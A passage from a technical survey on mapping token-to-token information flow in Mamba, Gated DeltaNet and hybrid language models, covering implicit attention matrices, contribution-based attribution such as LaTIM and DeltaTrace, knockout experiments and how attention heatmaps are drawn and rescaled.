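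Averaging weights over channels lets positive and negative weights cancel. If two channels give a token weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the average is zero and the map shows no connection. But each weight multiplies a different input, and if the inputs are 3 and −3, the token contributes 1.5 to both channels. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.5 and keeps the connection visible, but the map would look the same if both weights were 0.5. Neither average accounts for the size of each channel's input, whereas measures based on contributions do.

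The rescaling removes the overall scale of the entries. Since everything above the diagonal is zero, it amounts to dividing by the largest absolute value. A layer whose weights never exceed 0.001 then looks as active as one whose weights reach 10, and a single very large entry makes the rest of a matrix look empty. Ali and colleagues warn that some columns in their heatmaps look like diffuse attention but have little activity.

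They compared a Mamba language model with 130 million parameters to Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size, on the first 64 tokens of texts from the LAMBADA dataset. The maps looked alike, and in both models links between distant tokens appeared mainly in the deeper layers. The evidence of similarity is weak because they compared the maps by eye and rescaled the two models' matrices differently, applying a softmax to each row of the transformer's matrices. Averaged matrices are also poorly suited to attention rollout. Their rows contain negative numbers and have arbitrary sums, so the rollout scores are no longer shares.

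### Adding the gate and the convolution

The recurrence is only one part of a Mamba layer. Before it, a short convolution replaces each position's input with a weighted sum of that input and the few before it, and the result passes through the SiLU activation function. After the recurrence, a gate multiplies the output at each position by a number computed from the vector at that position. A map of the recurrence alone therefore misses the information that the convolution moves between tokens and the effect of the gate, which can suppress an entire row.

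Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, combined the pieces into one matrix per channel:

H = W′ α Z F.

Here α is the core's matrix, which the derivation above called M, and F is the convolution written as a matrix, with shifted copies of the filter as its rows. (Wolf and colleagues use the letter M for F.) SiLU multiplies its input u by sigmoid(u), so Z is a diagonal matrix with those sigmoids, held at the values they had in the pass. DecompX treats activation functions in the same way. W′ is a diagonal matrix with the gate values. Multiplying out gives

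H_ij = W′_i Σ_k α_ik Z_k F_kj.

The gate scales each row, the activation scales the columns of α, and the convolution blends neighbouring columns. These steps can change a map substantially. In the three-token example, the last row of the core's matrix is 0.45, 0.5 and 1. If the convolution averages each input with the previous one, and we ignore the activation, the weight on token 1 becomes 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.475, the weight on token 2 becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the weight on token 3 becomes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The largest weight is now on token 2 instead of token 3. A gate value of 0.1 at position 3 would then shrink the row to 0.0475, 0.075 and 0.05.

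Wolf and colleagues tested the full matrix mainly on an image classifier, Vision Mamba. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels of ImageNet photographs and averaged the classifier's accuracy. Lower is better when the most relevant pixels go first, and higher is better when the least relevant do:

| Map | Most relevant first, core only | Most relevant first, full matrix | Least relevant first, core only | Least relevant first, full matrix |
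|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the matrices | 17.3% | 13.3% | 34.0% | 47.7% |
| Rollout | 18.8% | 12.8% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| Matrices combined with gradients | 16.6% | 11.4% | 39.6% | 51.3% |

The full matrix did better in all six comparisons, and the gains were considerable. A second test checked how well the gradient-based map separated the object in a photograph from the background. Leaving out components showed which ones mattered:

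| Components in the matrix | Pixels classified correctly |
|---|---|
| All | 79.6% |
| Without the activation | 79.3% |
| Without the gate | 75.1% |
| State-space core alone | 72.4% |
| Without the convolution | 70.0% |

The matrix with the gate but without the convolution did worse than the core alone. The gate improved the map only when the matrix also included the convolution, which suggests that adding one missing piece to a map does not always make it more accurate. Implementation details may explain some of the differences, since Ali and colleagues had reported 74.7% rather than 72.4% for a map of the core on the same dataset. A classifier may also recognise a dog from its head, so a map that covers the whole dog is not necessarily more faithful.

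The evidence for language models is thinner. Wolf and colleagues used Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. By the definitions of Ali and colleagues, higher scores are better in the activation test and lower scores are better in the pruning test, but the caption of Wolf and colleagues' results table reverses the two. The activation test starts from a blank text and restores the most relevant tokens first, so a good ranking raises the probability of the correct answer early and gives a high score. The pruning test removes the least relevant tokens first and measures how far the output moves, so a good ranking gives a low error. The arrow in the table's header, the bold figures and the paper's discussion are all consistent with this reading.

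On that basis, the full matrix was better on both tests. The activation score rose from 0.915 to 0.934 for the smaller model and from 0.918 to 0.939 for the larger one, while the pruning error fell from 1.765 to 1.588 and from 1.239 to 1.082. The table has no scores for a random order of tokens, so it is hard to tell how much of a score such as 0.915 comes from the ranking.

A more practical test used AMPLIFY, which uses attribution scores to improve the worked examples in a prompt. Across two models and three tasks, accuracy averaged 1.2 percentage points higher with scores from the full matrix than with scores from the core. The improvement was concentrated in a few cases, and for the larger model the two kinds of score were nearly tied on two of the three tasks.

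### Mamba-2, Griffin and RWKV

Unrolling works for any layer whose state update is linear in the old state. These are the core weights for j < i in four designs:

| Layer | Weight from position i to token j | Can be negative | Number of matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | C_i A_i ⋯ A_(j+1) B_j | yes | one per channel |
| Mamba-2 | (a_i ⋯ a_(j+1)) · q_i·k_j | yes | one per head |
| Griffin | (a_i ⋯ a_(j+1)) · √(1 − a_j²) · g_j | no | one per channel |
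| RWKV | exp(k_j − (i − 1 − j)w) / Z_i | no | one per channel |

Mamba-2 simplifies the decay to a single number a_t, between 0 and 1, shared by the whole state. Each head's matrix then contains the query–key dot products, multiplied entry by entry by the accumulated decay. If every a_t is 1, this is attention without the softmax, usually called linear attention. A head typically uses one matrix for 64 or 128 channels, so the number of maps is similar to a transformer's. Mamba-2 also normalises after the gate, and Wolf and colleagues include this step as another diagonal matrix, fixed at its values from the forward pass.

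Griffin combines a recurrence with attention over a local window. In the recurrence, each channel's state is one number. The layer multiplies the old state by a_t and the new input by g_t√(1 − a_t²), where g_t is an input gate between 0 and 1. A channel that keeps 0.9 of its state therefore multiplies the new input by at most 0.44, and one that keeps 0.5 multiplies it by at most 0.87. The recurrence's weights are never negative, but the convolution and the output gate can still change the sign.

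RWKV, in the version that Wolf and colleagues analyse, is the closest to a softmax. Each channel has a scalar key k_j and a learned decay rate w. For the current token, exp(k_i + u) replaces the expression in the table, where u is a learned bonus. Z_i is the row's total before normalization. The core's rows are therefore non-negative and sum to one. If all keys and the bonus are 0 and w is 0.69, position 3 gives the three tokens weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A gate between 0 and 1 then scales the row, so a gate of 0.5 reduces these weights to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2.

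The formula for RWKV contains no query. The receiving position affects only how much of the channel's average passes through, not how that average weights earlier tokens. A dark cell in such a map shows that the source token had a high key and was recent, not that it matched a query from the receiving position, which is how people tend to read an attention map. RWKV also blends each token with the one before it, but Wolf and colleagues ignore this blending for the values, so the formula leaves out part of the layer.

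### Layers that erase as they write

Many recent hybrid models use another recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet. According to Verma, a quarter of the layers in Qwen3.5 are full attention and the rest are Gated DeltaNet. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, likewise describe the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as a hybrid made mostly of linear attention layers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built hybrids from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 transformers, and some versions use Gated DeltaNet in half of the layers.

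The state of such a layer is a matrix S that works like a lookup table. Linear attention stores a value v_t under a key k_t by adding v_t k_tᵀ to S. It reads by multiplying S by a query, which returns a sum of the stored values weighted by how well their keys match the query. It never removes stored values, so those with similar keys interfere with each other. DeltaNet corrects this with the delta rule. Before writing, it looks up what S returns for the new key, then stores only the difference between the new value and that result. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang et al., 2024) made the delta rule fast enough for training larger language models.

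Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a decay α_t, so that the layer can also clear the whole table. The update is

S_t = S_(t−1) α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ,

where α_t and β_t lie between 0 and 1 and β_t sets the strength of the write. The keys have length 1. The factor I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ erases what the table holds in the direction of the new key and leaves the directions at right angles to it alone.

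"Gated Delta Networks: Improving Mamba2 with Delta Rule" compares 1.3-billion-parameter models on finding an item hidden in a long text. With a passkey hidden in about 8,000 tokens, Mamba-2 succeeded 30% of the time and DeltaNet 99%. With a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens, Mamba-2 succeeded 56% of the time and DeltaNet 19%. Gated DeltaNet reached 92% on both. The decay in Mamba-2 weakens every stored value at the same rate, including the passkey, while DeltaNet has no quick way to clear irrelevant material.

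The unrolling goes as before, except that new factors now multiply the state from the right. If A_s stands for α_s(I − β_s k_s k_sᵀ), the state at position i is the sum over j of β_j v_j k_jᵀ A_(j+1) ⋯ A_i. Multiplying by the query q_i turns everything after v_j into a single number, which is the weight of token j:

M_ij = β_j k_jᵀ A_(j+1) ⋯ A_i q_i.

The same number multiplies every component of v_j, so each head has one matrix.

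A two-token example shows how erasing changes the weights. Set every α and β to 1, and let the keys be k_1 = (1, 0) and k_2 = (0.6, 0.8). After the first token, the table holds v_1 under k_1. At the second token, looking up k_2 returns 0.6v_1, so the layer stores v_2 − 0.6v_1 under k_2. Now let the query at position 2 be (0, 1). Its dot product is 0 with k_1 and 0.8 with k_2, so the output is 0.8v_2 − 0.48v_1. Token 1's weight of −0.48 comes entirely from the subtraction made when the layer wrote token 2.

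A token can also have zero weight even when its key matches the query well. If the second key equals the first, the layer overwrites v_1 completely, so token 1 has zero weight at position 2 and every later position. *Gated Delta Networks* mentions a variant in which β_t can approach 2. Repeating a key then reverses the sign of the older token's weight.

Erasing creates a trap for anyone who extracts a map from the training code. Yang, Wang and colleagues show that the output of DeltaNet equals a masked table of query–key dot products times a matrix U. This looks exactly like attention, but the rows of U are not the tokens' values. They are what the layer actually stored, such as v_2 − 0.6v_1 in the example, so each row can contain parts of all earlier tokens. A heatmap of the dot products would show 0 and 0.8 at position 2, where the true weights are −0.48 and 0.8. The correct matrix is

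M = (QKᵀ ⊙ mask) (I + L)⁻¹ diag(β),

where L has the entries β_t k_t·k_s for s < t and zeros elsewhere. In the example, L has a single entry of 0.6, and multiplying the row (0, 0.8) by the inverse gives (−0.48, 0.8). For Gated DeltaNet, each entry (i, j) also needs the accumulated decay α_(j+1) ⋯ α_i as a factor.

This matrix covers only the core. A Gated DeltaNet layer also has a convolution over four tokens before the core, and a normalisation and an output gate after it. Wolf and colleagues did not treat delta-rule layers, but their method of wrapping the core in further matrices should apply here. Because of the product of A factors, any calculation of a token's influence has to account for every later write. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which computes signed scores for input tokens, does this by working backwards through the states.

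Newer layers have more complicated factors. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these layers in a common notation. In Kimi Delta Attention, each component of the key decays at its own rate, so the decay can no longer be multiplied in at the end as a single number. Gated DeltaNet-2 (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) has separate gates for erasing and writing, and the write gate acts on each component of the value separately. A head therefore again has a different matrix for every channel, although these matrices differ only in how their columns are scaled. In Gated KalmaNet, the strongest layer in the comparison by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the direction in which the layer erases depends on all the keys so far, so the weight between two positions can change because of tokens that came before both of them.

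The limit on rank applies to all these matrices. Verma gives the size of the Gated DeltaNet state in Qwen3.5 as 128 × 128, however long the text is. Within a head, later positions therefore have at most 128 independent ways of combining the earlier ones. In practice they may use fewer. Nazari and Rusch found that they could often remove about half of the key and query channels from trained models with only a modest loss in prediction quality.

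## Measuring flow in state-space and hybrid models

The entries of a state-space layer's mixing matrix are weights, so they can mislead in the same way as attention weights. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) therefore splits a Mamba layer's output into one contribution vector per source token. It scores each vector by its length or with ALTI, which also takes its direction into account.

### Splitting a Mamba layer by source token

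If we fix the decays and gates at their values from one forward pass, every step in a Mamba-1 layer except the SiLU activation is linear, so applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results.

SiLU is a problem because it follows the short convolution. At each position, the convolution sums parts from four tokens, the current one and the three before it, and SiLU of this sum is not the sum of SiLU applied to each part. Suppose two tokens supply the parts 2 and −2. Their sum is 0, so SiLU outputs 0. Applied to each part separately, SiLU gives 1.76 and −0.24, which add up to 1.52.

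Pitorro and Treviso's method, LaTIM, accepts this error and applies SiLU to each part separately. They also tried first- and second-order Taylor expansions of SiLU around zero, but those were less accurate in every layer. If p_(j→m) is the part of the convolution's output at position m that came from token j, the recurrence's output at position i contains

v_(i←j) = Σ_m M_im SiLU(p_(j→m))

from token j, where m runs from j to j + 3 but not beyond i. Each channel uses its own matrix M. Multiplying by the gate values at position i and then by the output matrix gives the token's contribution. For Mamba-2, LaTIM also fixes the normalisation after the gate, as Wolf and colleagues do.

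In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, the average error grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. To remove it, Pitorro and Treviso continued training the model while gradually replacing SiLU with the identity function, which made the split exact. They then used the maps to align words in translations. The alignment error rate was 0.47 for the original model and 0.46 for both the exact version and a control that kept SiLU during the same extra training. Translation quality was nearly the same in all three. The approximation error therefore seems to matter little for word alignment.

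Wolf and colleagues' fixed sigmoid factor also makes the parts add up, without retraining. In the example, the factor is sigmoid(0) = 0.5, so the parts 2 and −2 become 1 and −1, which sum to the true output, 0. LaTIM's values have a different merit, since each is what SiLU would produce if that part were the only input.

### Copying, translation and retrieval

Pitorro and Treviso trained small Mamba models to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A model that copies correctly must get each token from its source, so a good map should have a dark diagonal. They also counted the two neighbouring diagonals as correct, because the maps showed that the models had learned a pattern slightly off the main one. The table gives the average precision in the layer where each model copied. It is 1 if all the correct cells outrank all the others:

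| Score | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Implicit attention with gradients | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – |
| LaTIM, length | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.44 | 0.70 |

MambaLRP adapts relevance propagation to Mamba-1. LaTIM's advantage is large in Mamba-2 and modest in Mamba-1, where even its best version ranks many wrong cells above correct ones.

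The gap was also wide on German-to-English translation, where people had marked which words correspond. With the best layer chosen for each score, the alignment error rate across four models was 0.44 to 0.52 for LaTIM's lengths and 0.84 to 0.85 for implicit attention. Scores for the whole model did not improve on LaTIM's best layer. ALTI-Logit's error rate was 0.63 to 0.69, and MambaLRP's was 0.47 and 0.50 on the two Mamba-1 models. However, choosing the best layer after seeing the results gives the single-layer scores an advantage over the whole-model scores.

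In the retrieval tests, pretrained Mamba-2 models had to return the number stored under a given name. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the 370-million-parameter model was always right when the text contained one name, but was right 58% of the time with two names and 33% with four. With two names, it was right 65% of the time if the requested one came first and 47% if it came second. The paper's main text states that accuracy falls when the requested name comes first, but its detailed results show the reverse for all four model sizes.

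In one failure, the model should have answered 5661907 but gave the number stored under the other name. LaTIM's map highlighted both numbers, while the implicit attention map also highlighted irrelevant words such as "mentioned". This is a single example judged by eye, but it fits the results on copying.

Another task was to find the three most frequent made-up words in a passage. One word appeared 68 times, and LaTIM gave its first few occurrences much higher scores than the rest. Pitorro and Treviso suggest that this decline may explain why the models count badly. The layers may write less into the state when a word has already appeared. The state's decay cannot be the direct cause of the decline, because it weakens old tokens more than recent ones and would favour the last occurrences.

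### Cutting connections in Mamba

A knockout tests a map by cutting a connection the map marks as important and measuring the change in the output. In a transformer, setting one attention score to minus infinity cuts the connection between two positions in that head. The obvious equivalent in Mamba is to remove the matching term, M_ij times the input at j, from the recurrence's output at i.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tried cutting off a token in a Mamba-1 model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model could often still use the token, both for copying and for recalling facts, because the convolution had already spread it into the inputs at the next three positions and the recurrence carried it onwards.

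In the three-token Mamba example, more than half of token 1's weight at position 3 leaks through the convolution. The last row of the core matrix is 0.45, 0.5 and 1, and the convolution averages each input with the previous one. Token 1 therefore has a total weight of 0.475 at position 3, of which 0.225 enters the recurrence at position 1 and 0.25 at position 2. Setting the core entry for token 1 to zero removes only the 0.225. Removing the leaked 0.25 exactly would require splitting SiLU's output by token, a split that LaTIM approximates.

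Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore used a coarser intervention. They replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. This stops the token's information from reaching later positions through those layers. They tested 700 facts, each with a subject (such as "Eiffel Tower") and a relation (such as "is located in"). Blocking the tokens outside the subject in the early and middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject lowered the probability in the early layers, where the model presumably joins the pieces of a name, and around layers 43 to 48 of 64, where it seems to pass information about the subject to later tokens. Because the intervention also changes every position between the blocked token and the end, it cannot show whether the subject's information went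 straight to the last position.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to the finer cut. They set the entries of the implicit matrix from chosen tokens to the last position to zero, in windows of nine layers. Their tests used 672 facts that all the main models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They compared Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, a larger model built on the Mamba-1 design, with GPT-2:

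| Connection cut | Mamba models | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to last position | Large drop in the later middle layers | Large drop in the later middle layers |
| Relation to last position | Matters mainly in late layers | Matters mainly in very early layers |
| First token to last position | Little effect | Large drop |
| Last position to itself | Big rise in late layers for Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Little effect |

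The agreement in the first row suggests both kinds of model move a subject's information to the last position at a similar depth. Mamba depends only weakly on the first token, as expected, because its layers need no attention sink.

The rise in the last row is harder to explain. When Endy and colleagues cut the last position's connection to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. In the smaller windows, they traced this effect to the last layer alone. They leave the cause open. The connection was lowering the probability of the correct answer, and a map of absolute weights or lengths would have marked it as important without showing the direction of its effect.

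These cuts do not stop information from leaking through the convolution. A large drop is still good evidence that a connection matters, but a small drop may mean that the information passed through the convolution instead. When a whole subject is cut, most of the leaked information goes to other subject tokens, which are also cut. The rest goes to the next few tokens. In "Beats Music is owned by", these tokens belong to the relation, so cutting the relation can also remove information about the subject. This may partly explain Mamba's late dependence on the relation.

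Endy and colleagues also divided the channels by how fast their state decays. Cutting the subject's connections only in the slowest third had almost the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fastest third did almost nothing. Decay partly explains this result. A channel that keeps half its state at each token retains only 0.1% of a token's information after ten more tokens, so there is hardly anything to cut, while a channel that keeps 99% retains about 90%. This is a reason to separate the slow channels when mapping long-range flow instead of averaging over all channels.

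### Acting by making the state forget

LaTIM multiplies the entries of the implicit matrix by the inputs, and the finer knockouts set entries to zero. Both methods miss the effect of a token that clears the state, like the zero in the task of counting runs of ones. Xu and colleagues proved that in Mamba-2 layers, a token at position s affects a later output at position t through two separate flows, one from what it writes into the state and the other from how much of the old state it preserves.

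Removing only the write changes the output by exactly M_ts x_s, which is what the map records. Removing only the decay changes it by

(e^F − 1) Σ_(j<s) M_tj x_j,

where F is the token's step size times the layer's decay rate, so the token multiplies the old state by e^(−F). This second change contains the entries of the earlier tokens but not M_ts.

In the scalar recurrence, let the second token write nothing, so that B_2 = 0. The other B values and all the C values are 1, and A_3 is 0.5. The last row of the matrix then depends on A_2, the share of the state that survives the second token:

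| Second token's decay factor | from token 1 | from token 2 | from token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A_2 = 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| A_2 = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The second token has a score of zero in both rows, yet its decay controls how much the first token contributes. The formula gives the same result. With A_2 = 0.01, e^F is 100, so removing the decay raises the first token's weight by 99 × 0.005 = 0.495, from 0.005 to 0.5.

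In a real Mamba layer, a token that clears the state usually also writes strongly, because both depend on its step size. Its entry can still be close to zero if later positions read the state in a direction orthogonal to what it wrote. Gated DeltaNet has separate gates for clearing and writing, so a token can clear the state and write nothing.

Xu and colleagues compare this second flow to a program in which a secret value decides which branch runs, so the value affects the result without being copied into it. Attention has no equivalent for small changes, because a token's own attention weight limits all of its effects, including those through its key, while a state-space layer has no such limit.

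Knocking out the second column would also show no effect here, because the entry is already zero. The coarser cut of Sen Sharma and colleagues would detect the effect, because Mamba-1 computes its decays from the same convolved inputs that the cut replaces. But that cut cannot separate forgetting from writing. One could plot the formula for the second flow as a separate map, with one score for how much each token erased.

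### Passing credit back through the memory

*DeltaTrace* handles both flows by comparing two complete runs of the model. One run uses the original prompt, and the other replaces all the tokens under study with an end-of-sequence marker. Both runs score the same response, and the method divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the tokens. Tokens that made the response more likely get positive scores, those that made it less likely get negative scores, and the scores add up to the total difference.

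The method works backwards through the model like an ordinary gradient calculation, but it replaces each slope at a single point with the average slope between the two runs. If an input to ReLU changes from −1 to 3, the output changes from 0 to 3, so the average slope is 3/4. The gradient at 3 is 1, which would give a change of 4.

Dividing a product's change between its two factors requires a rule, because both factors can change. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while a value rises from 1 to 2, so their product rises from 0.2 to 1.2. *DeltaTrace* multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor's old and new values. This attributes 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 to the weight and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 to the value, which add up to the full change of 1.

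In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the method first splits the credit for an output between the query and the memory that the query read. It then traces the memory's share back one token at a time. At each step, some of the credit goes to that token's value, key and two gates, and the rest goes to the memory before it. Because several factors change at once, the method does the calculation in two opposite orders and averages the results.

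Assigning credit to the gates captures forgetting. Take the scalar example again, with A_2 = 0.01 and an input of 2 from the first token. Suppose that masking both tokens would change the first input to 0 and A_2 to 1. The output at position 3 is 0.01 higher in the original run than in the masked one. If the second token is restored first, the first token gets 0.01 and the second gets 0, whereas restoring the first token first gives them 1 and −0.99. The averages are 0.505 and −0.495, so the second token gets a negative score for erasing most of the first token's contribution, although its entry in the mixing matrix is zero.

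The two large scores nearly cancel, and their sizes depend on the choice of reference. If the masked second token had also cleared the state, its score would be zero. The *DeltaTrace* scores therefore apply only to replacing these tokens with this marker, and another marker could give different scores.

The study tested the method on the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B against an earlier method for multi-token responses called FlashTrace. Recall is the share of the relevant tokens that a method ranked near the top. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, it is the share of questions for which the method found every supporting sentence. The deletion score comes from masking the highest-ranked tokens first and is lower if the response's probability falls early:

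| Task | FlashTrace recall | DeltaTrace recall | FlashTrace deletion score | DeltaTrace deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys | 52.9% | 71.9% | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Look up 8 keys | 10.7% | 14.6% | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Follow a variable through 6 steps | 83.1% | 97.4% | 0.130 | 0.115 |
| HotpotQA | 58.3% | 95.8% | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| MATH | – | – | 0.378 | 0.264 |

*DeltaTrace* had the higher recall on all 11 tasks with marked evidence and the better deletion score on 9 of 13. The deletion test favors *DeltaTrace* because it masks tokens with the same marker that the method uses as its reference. Recall avoids this problem, but it only measures agreement with the evidence that the task's designers marked, and the model may also have used other evidence.

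It is also unclear how much the backward pass through memory contributed. On the six lookup tasks, the average lead in recall was 13.5 percentage points in the hybrid and 12.0 in Qwen3-8B, which has only attention layers. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from parts of the method that work equally well on transformers.

### Maps of hybrid models

The easiest map of a hybrid model to build shows only its attention layers, because existing tools can read their weights directly. Such a map can completely miss a token's contribution. Suppose position 3 puts all its attention on position 2, but a recurrent layer below has already mixed tokens 1 and 2 into position 2 with weights of 0.9 and 1. The attention map shows no connection from token 1 to position 3, although token 1 accounts for nearly half of the weight in what position 3 receives. The map also can't show when a recurrent layer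 above the attention layer carries what one position retrieved to later positions, or when a token makes a recurrent layer forget.

How much this matters depends on what each kind of layer does. According to *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026), attention is in theory better suited to retrieving past tokens, for example to copy text or match brackets, and recurrent layers are better suited to updating a state as events occur in order. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) describes a small hybrid in which the word "it" attended to "tree", the noun it referred to. This is consistent with attention looking up specific words while the recurrent layers keep a running summary, but the evidence is from only one sentence. If this division holds generally, an attention map of a hybrid will show where a quoted name came from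 but not how the model kept track of a changing quantity.

Xu and colleagues tested a tool that uses attention weights to predict which parts of a prompt a model used in its output. In the hybrid Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, 21 of the 42 layers are Mamba-2 layers and only 4 are attention layers, and the tool read just those 4. Its score, an average of the F1 scores for used and unused text, was 81.1, compared with 84.1 to 86.7 for three transformers, so the four layers evidently contained most of the information it needed. But when the transformers processed the same prompts and Nemotron's responses, their complete attention predicted what Nemotron had used slightly better than Nemotron's own partial attention did, with scores of 83.2 to 84.3.

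A complete map of a hybrid model has to put attention and recurrent layers on the same scale. Attention weights and the recurrent layers' implicit weights are not comparable, because only attention rows must sum to one, but both kinds of layer add contribution vectors to the same residual stream. One could therefore apply the ALTI formula to LaTIM's vectors for the recurrent layers and the usual vectors for the attention layers, then multiply the resulting matrices to get a rollout for the whole model. Pitorro and Treviso tested LaTIM only on pure Mamba models and warn that hybrid layers might need further changes to the method.

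In a hybrid model, later recurrent layers could overwrite what attention retrieved, which would make even a correct attention map of little use. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, found evidence that the information survives. They gave models a list of 35 keys with their values and asked for one of them, then trained a linear classifier to identify the position of the requested pair from the vector at the last position. For pairs in the middle of the list, the classifier's accuracy at the best layer averaged 41% in recurrent models, 88% in transformers and 98% in hybrids. In two models with 2.7 billion parameters and the same training data, accuracy at the final layer was 55% for Mamba-2 and 91% for a version with some attention layers. These results show that the information is present, but they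 don't show whether the model uses it to answer.

Hoang and colleagues also proved a condition under which an attention layer's update must survive. Run the model twice on the same text, once with the update and once without it, and let D be the size of the difference between the two residual streams just after the attention layer. Each later Mamba-2 block adds its output to the stream. If a difference of a given size in a block's input can change its output by at most s times that size, with s below 1, then the difference after k blocks is between

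(1 − s)^k D and (1 + s)^k D.

The lower limit holds because the residual stream carries the whole difference forward and a block can cancel at most a fraction s of it. After ten blocks, at least about 35% of the difference remains if s = 0.1, but only about 0.1% is guaranteed to remain if s = 0.5. If s reaches 1, a single block could cancel the difference completely. The limit's usefulness therefore depends on the value of s in a trained model. The limit also applies to the difference over all positions together, so it does not guarantee that the retrieved information stays at the position where the attention map shows it arriving.

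## Drawing the map, from one sentence to a long reasoning trace

Each of these methods produces a table of numbers, which then has to be turned into a picture. The same table can lead a reader to different conclusions, depending on what the picture averages, leaves out or rescales.

### From numbers to colours

A model with 48 layers of 40 heads computes 1,920 attention matrices for one text, so most maps average them, which can hide a decisive head. If one head gives a token a weight of 0.96 and 31 others give it 0.01 each, the average is about 0.04. Separate maps would show that head, but the reader would have to find it among hundreds of others.

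The length of a head's output vector helps in deciding which heads to look at first. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an internal vector to give each word a score. On 100 factual prompts, they compared the 50 top-scoring words for each head in GPT-2 medium with the 50 for its whole attention block. Only the few heads with the longest output vectors shared many of these words with their block.

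The first column usually contains an attention sink. If the sink holds 0.9 of a row's weight and the next two tokens hold 0.06 and 0.01, both tokens look white on a colour scale from 0 to 0.9. Blanking the column and ending the scale at 0.06 makes the difference between them visible. Like rescaling the rows, this also makes an idle head look active, so the caption should state how much weight the blanked column held.

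Rows differ in scale too. The weights in row i sum to one across i tokens, so evenly spread attention gives each token 0.25 in row 4 and 0.001 in row 1,000. On a single colour scale, the lower rows fade. Dividing every row by its largest entry prevents this, but then each row has a cell of the darkest colour even if no token got much more weight than the others. Another option is to multiply row i by i, so that even attention gives every token a value of 1. The last row of the three-token example (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) then becomes 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6.

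Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, gave the darkest colour to every value above the 99.5th percentile of its matrix. This keeps a few extreme cells from washing out the rest. But each matrix has its own cut-off, so the same shade can stand for different weights in different heads.

A threshold can remove most of the weight without any visible sign. For example, if a row has ten weights of 0.02 and 800 weights of 0.001, a map of the ten strongest sources shows only 20% of the attention.

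Models often split a rare word into several tokens, so a map with one cell per word has to merge them. Summing the weights over a source word's tokens and averaging over a receiving word's tokens keeps each row's total at one. Averaging over the source tokens instead of summing can reverse the ranking of source words. If a three-token word has a weight of 0.1 on each token and a one-token word has a weight of 0.2, the sums are 0.3 and 0.2, but the averages are 0.1 and 0.2.

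### Heatmaps, lines and layered graphs

A heatmap has a cell for every pair of positions, so it shows low attention as well as high. But a text of 4,096 tokens needs 4,096 rows, and a 4K screen has only 2,160 rows of pixels. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), a tool for studying models that write code, makes the heatmap smaller by grouping tokens. A parser finds the structure of the program, the user chooses a unit such as the expression, the line or the block, and the tool draws the attention between units. It can also show how much attention later tokens gave to a chosen token, for each head and on average. A user who becomes suspicious of a token after seeing the map can replace it and let the model continue from there.

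BertViz, which Vig released in 2019, prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each receiving token to its sources. Stronger lines mean larger weights, and each head has its own colour. This is probably the easiest display to read for a short sentence, since the words stay in order and readers can follow each line. But in a left-to-right model, the number of possible lines grows from 210 for 20 tokens to 20,100 for 200.

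To follow information through several layers, a tool needs a layered graph. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) draws the layers of BERT as rings. BERT's classification token, after the last layer, is at the centre. The first ring contains the tokens that received high attention from it. The next ring contains the tokens that those attended to in the layer below, and the rings continue outwards to the shallowest layer.

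The display can overlay BERT before and after training on a task. In one question-and-answer pair, the trained version attended from "what" to the answer, "jacksonvillians or jaxons", and the original did not. DeRose and colleagues chose attention over gradients partly because gradients mean little for the original model, whose classification layer is untrained. But the edges are attention weights, so a token can appear on a ring without contributing much.

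VISIT draws a more detailed graph of GPT-2. Its nodes include heads, the value vectors of earlier tokens and neurons in the feed-forward network. The logit lens labels each node with a word, and the node's colour shows how highly that node ranks the model's final prediction. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", one attention block raises the probability of "Tokyo" from below 1% to 25%. The labels on its two largest heads are "Yamato" and "cities". Unlike a map of attention weights, the graph can also show opposition, such as a head that ranks the eventual answer last.

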